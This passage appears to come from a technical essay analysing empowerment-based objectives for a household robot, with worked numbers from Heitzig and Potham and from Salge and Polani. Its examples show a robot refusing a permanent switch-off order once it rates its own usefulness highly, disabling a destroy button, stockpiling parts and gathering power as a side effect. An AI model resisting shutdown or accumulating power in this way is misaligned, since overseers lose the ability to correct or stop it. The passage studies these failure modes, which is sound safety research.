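*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes self-preservation as a means from self-preservation as an end. It quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Survival is a useful means to almost any task, and a robot without E_R has only this reason to survive.

An important advantage of derived self-preservation is that a robot with only a human-empowerment term has no reason to survive at people's expense once it has correctly worked out that it is no use to them. A robot with a self-empowerment term would keep guarding its charger even after people had abandoned it.

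Without the term, the robot's survival can count for at most d, the robot's estimate of what its help is worth. With a capped term, the designer sets this maximum, which is w·c = 0.4 bits in the example. Nobody sets d, which rises as people come to rely on the robot, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

If a person orders the robot to switch off permanently, refusing reduces the person's empowerment by about 39.5 bit-steps at γ = 0.99. Obeying reduces it by 100d, where d is the empowerment, in bits, that the robot's help adds at each step. The robot therefore refuses if it estimates d to be above 0.395 bits. If it estimates 0.5 bits when the true value is 0.1, it refuses, and the person loses 39.5 bit-steps instead of the 10 they would have lost if it had obeyed.

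Better training can make a refusal more likely. If the robot expects to carry out a yes-or-no request correctly 80% of the time, its help is worth 0.28 bits under the channel-capacity formula, and the robot obeys. If it expects to be correct 90% of the time, its help is worth 0.53 bits, and the robot refuses.

The order to switch off doesn't itself change the estimate, because the objective doesn't depend on people's actual goals. A firm wish to be rid of the robot counts as only one of many goals the person might have. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. A repeated order to switch off could then count for much more.

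The other designs also have this problem. Any robot whose human term reaches far enough ahead has the same derived reason to survive. Capping E_R at 0.4 bits doesn't limit that reason's contribution, d, so the capped robot's survival can count for up to 0.4 + d. Even a maintenance goal that lapses on command leaves d in place, because the human term still counts the help that the person would lose.

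A robot that learns from rewards could also come to treat a means as an end again. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If training rewards useful steps towards shutdown as ends in themselves, the agent earns a little reward for each step and so has a reason to stay on and keep earning. In the same way, a robot that learned to keep its battery charged for the person's sake might come to value the charge itself.

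### Boxes full of switches

Removing the term doesn't prevent the robot from gaining power as a side effect. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot opening a series of boxes. Each box contains switches that control separate features of the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable switches and opens the next box. It keeps the others because handing them over would take time and wouldn't increase anybody's power.

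After ten boxes, each with four readable switches out of ten, the person has 40 switches and the robot has 60. The robot doesn't use its switches. But if the next box opens only after somebody has flipped the leftover switches, the robot flips them without knowing what people would want them to do. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power seeking. Their more realistic example is a robot that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand.

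They reply that such power may be harmless if people gain power as well, which is reasonable while the robot works properly and its model is right. But 60 switches would be dangerous if the robot broke down or somebody hijacked it, even if it had never touched any of them. A cap on E_R wouldn't help either, because the robot collects the switches for the person's sake.

The calculation already accounts for some danger. If a few switches could destroy the world, a soft maximiser would have some chance of flipping one by mistake, so at some point it would do better to stop opening boxes. With a lower β_r, that point comes sooner, but the robot is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the robot assume it will make more mistakes when it evaluates plans, and then act more carefully than it assumed.

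### Planning for the robot's own failure

Heitzig and Potham also propose that the robot plan for its own breakdown. The designer has it assume that, at every step, it has a chance greater than 1 − γ_r of breaking down, so at γ_r = 0.99 the robot plans as if it will last fewer than 100 steps on average. This should discourage it from making people dependent on it. For example, if the robot were the only one who knew a door code, it would have a reason to write the code on the wall.

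The designer should keep this chance fixed, whatever the robot does. If spare parts could reduce it, the robot would have a new reason to collect them.

A second addition is a chance that the robot becomes corrupted, after which the calculation reverses the sign of human power, as if the robot had begun to minimise it. Keeping the 60 switches would then count as a drawback, and the robot might have a reason to hand them over or disable them.

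The button example contains no such failures. It also assumes that the person is as likely to destroy a working robot as a faulty one, though the main reason for having a destroy button is to destroy faulty robots. Suppose the person has 5 bits of empowerment with a working robot, 4 with none and 0 with a faulty one, and the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of becoming permanently faulty. At γ = 0.99, a robot that nobody can destroy is worth about 55 bit-steps to the person. If the person would destroy it as soon as it failed, it is worth about 91.

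The robot would benefit from disabling the button only if the person accidentally destroyed a working robot on more than about 0.7% of steps, seven times the failure rate. If the robot ignored the possibility of its own failure, any risk of accidental destruction would be enough reason to disable the button, unless the button itself added options. Planning for failure therefore does more to make this robot accept destruction than leaving out E_R does.

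### The building with only a human term

In a single choice, a robot that strictly maximises human empowerment alone stays on its dock for the same reasons as a robot with maintenance goals.

The long horizon that makes the robot look after itself also gives it a reason to resume some stockpiling. If spare parts raise the robot's chance of working through the night from 95% to 99.9%, and its help is worth 1 bit, the parts add 0.049 bits to the person's expected power. The same parts were worth only 0.0196 to the capped robot. Removing the term can therefore give the robot a stronger incentive to stockpile than capping it does.

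In the draining battery case, suppose the robot is 20 steps from its charger with 20 units left. If it stays, the person gets 20 more steps of help, worth 18.2d at γ = 0.99, and then nothing. If it leaves to recharge, the person waits 40 steps, or a little longer for charging, and then gets help worth about 66.9d. The robot leaves for any positive d if γ is above about 0.976. At γ = 0.9 it stays until it is stranded.

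If the person is on holiday for longer than the forecast covers, d is zero and the robot has no reason to recharge, so its battery is flat when the person returns.

The robot obeys an order to stop for the night, with or without a stockpile, but it refuses an order to stop permanently once d exceeds 0.395 bits.

This design does best with the burst pipe. Without a self-empowerment term, the robot gets no reward for keeping other equipment instead of the battery and the lifting tool. Heitzig and Potham's objective also gives the emergency more weight than a plain average would. With ξ and η at 1 and no extra aversion to uncertainty, one night in 1,000 at zero bits lowers the person's long-term power by 0.044 bits, about nine times the 0.005 bits under a plain average. But the robot still needs a forecast that includes burst pipes.

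### Short horizons and convenient models

A robot with a three-step horizon and only a human-empowerment term doesn't look after itself. The person's options over those three steps are the same whether the robot's battery is full or nearly empty, unless the person needs the robot during that time. A separate self-empowerment term at least lowers the score when the battery is about to run out, though it may then be too late for the robot to reach the charger.

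Extending the forecast takes a lot of computation. Heitzig and Potham give an upper bound on the error from cutting off a forecast after H steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to γ^H, but it also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99. Offsetting that factor alone takes about 1,375 steps. The bound covers the worst case, so the real error may be far smaller.

Errors in the model can push d in either direction. Salge and Polani note that uncertainty lowers empowerment whether it comes from the world or from the robot's inexperience. A robot new to a household may therefore undervalue the help it gives and neglect its battery. Salge and Polani also expect such a robot to avoid unfamiliar people at first, and suggest that it would need something like the socialisation of a young animal.

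The opposite error, overestimating how often people will ask for help, is more dangerous. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and hence "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. If the model predicts that residents will ask for help every hour when they actually ask once a week, the robot has a strong reason to stockpile parts and resist being switched off, because it calculates that doing so benefits the residents. The owner could check for this error by comparing the predicted number of requests with the actual number.
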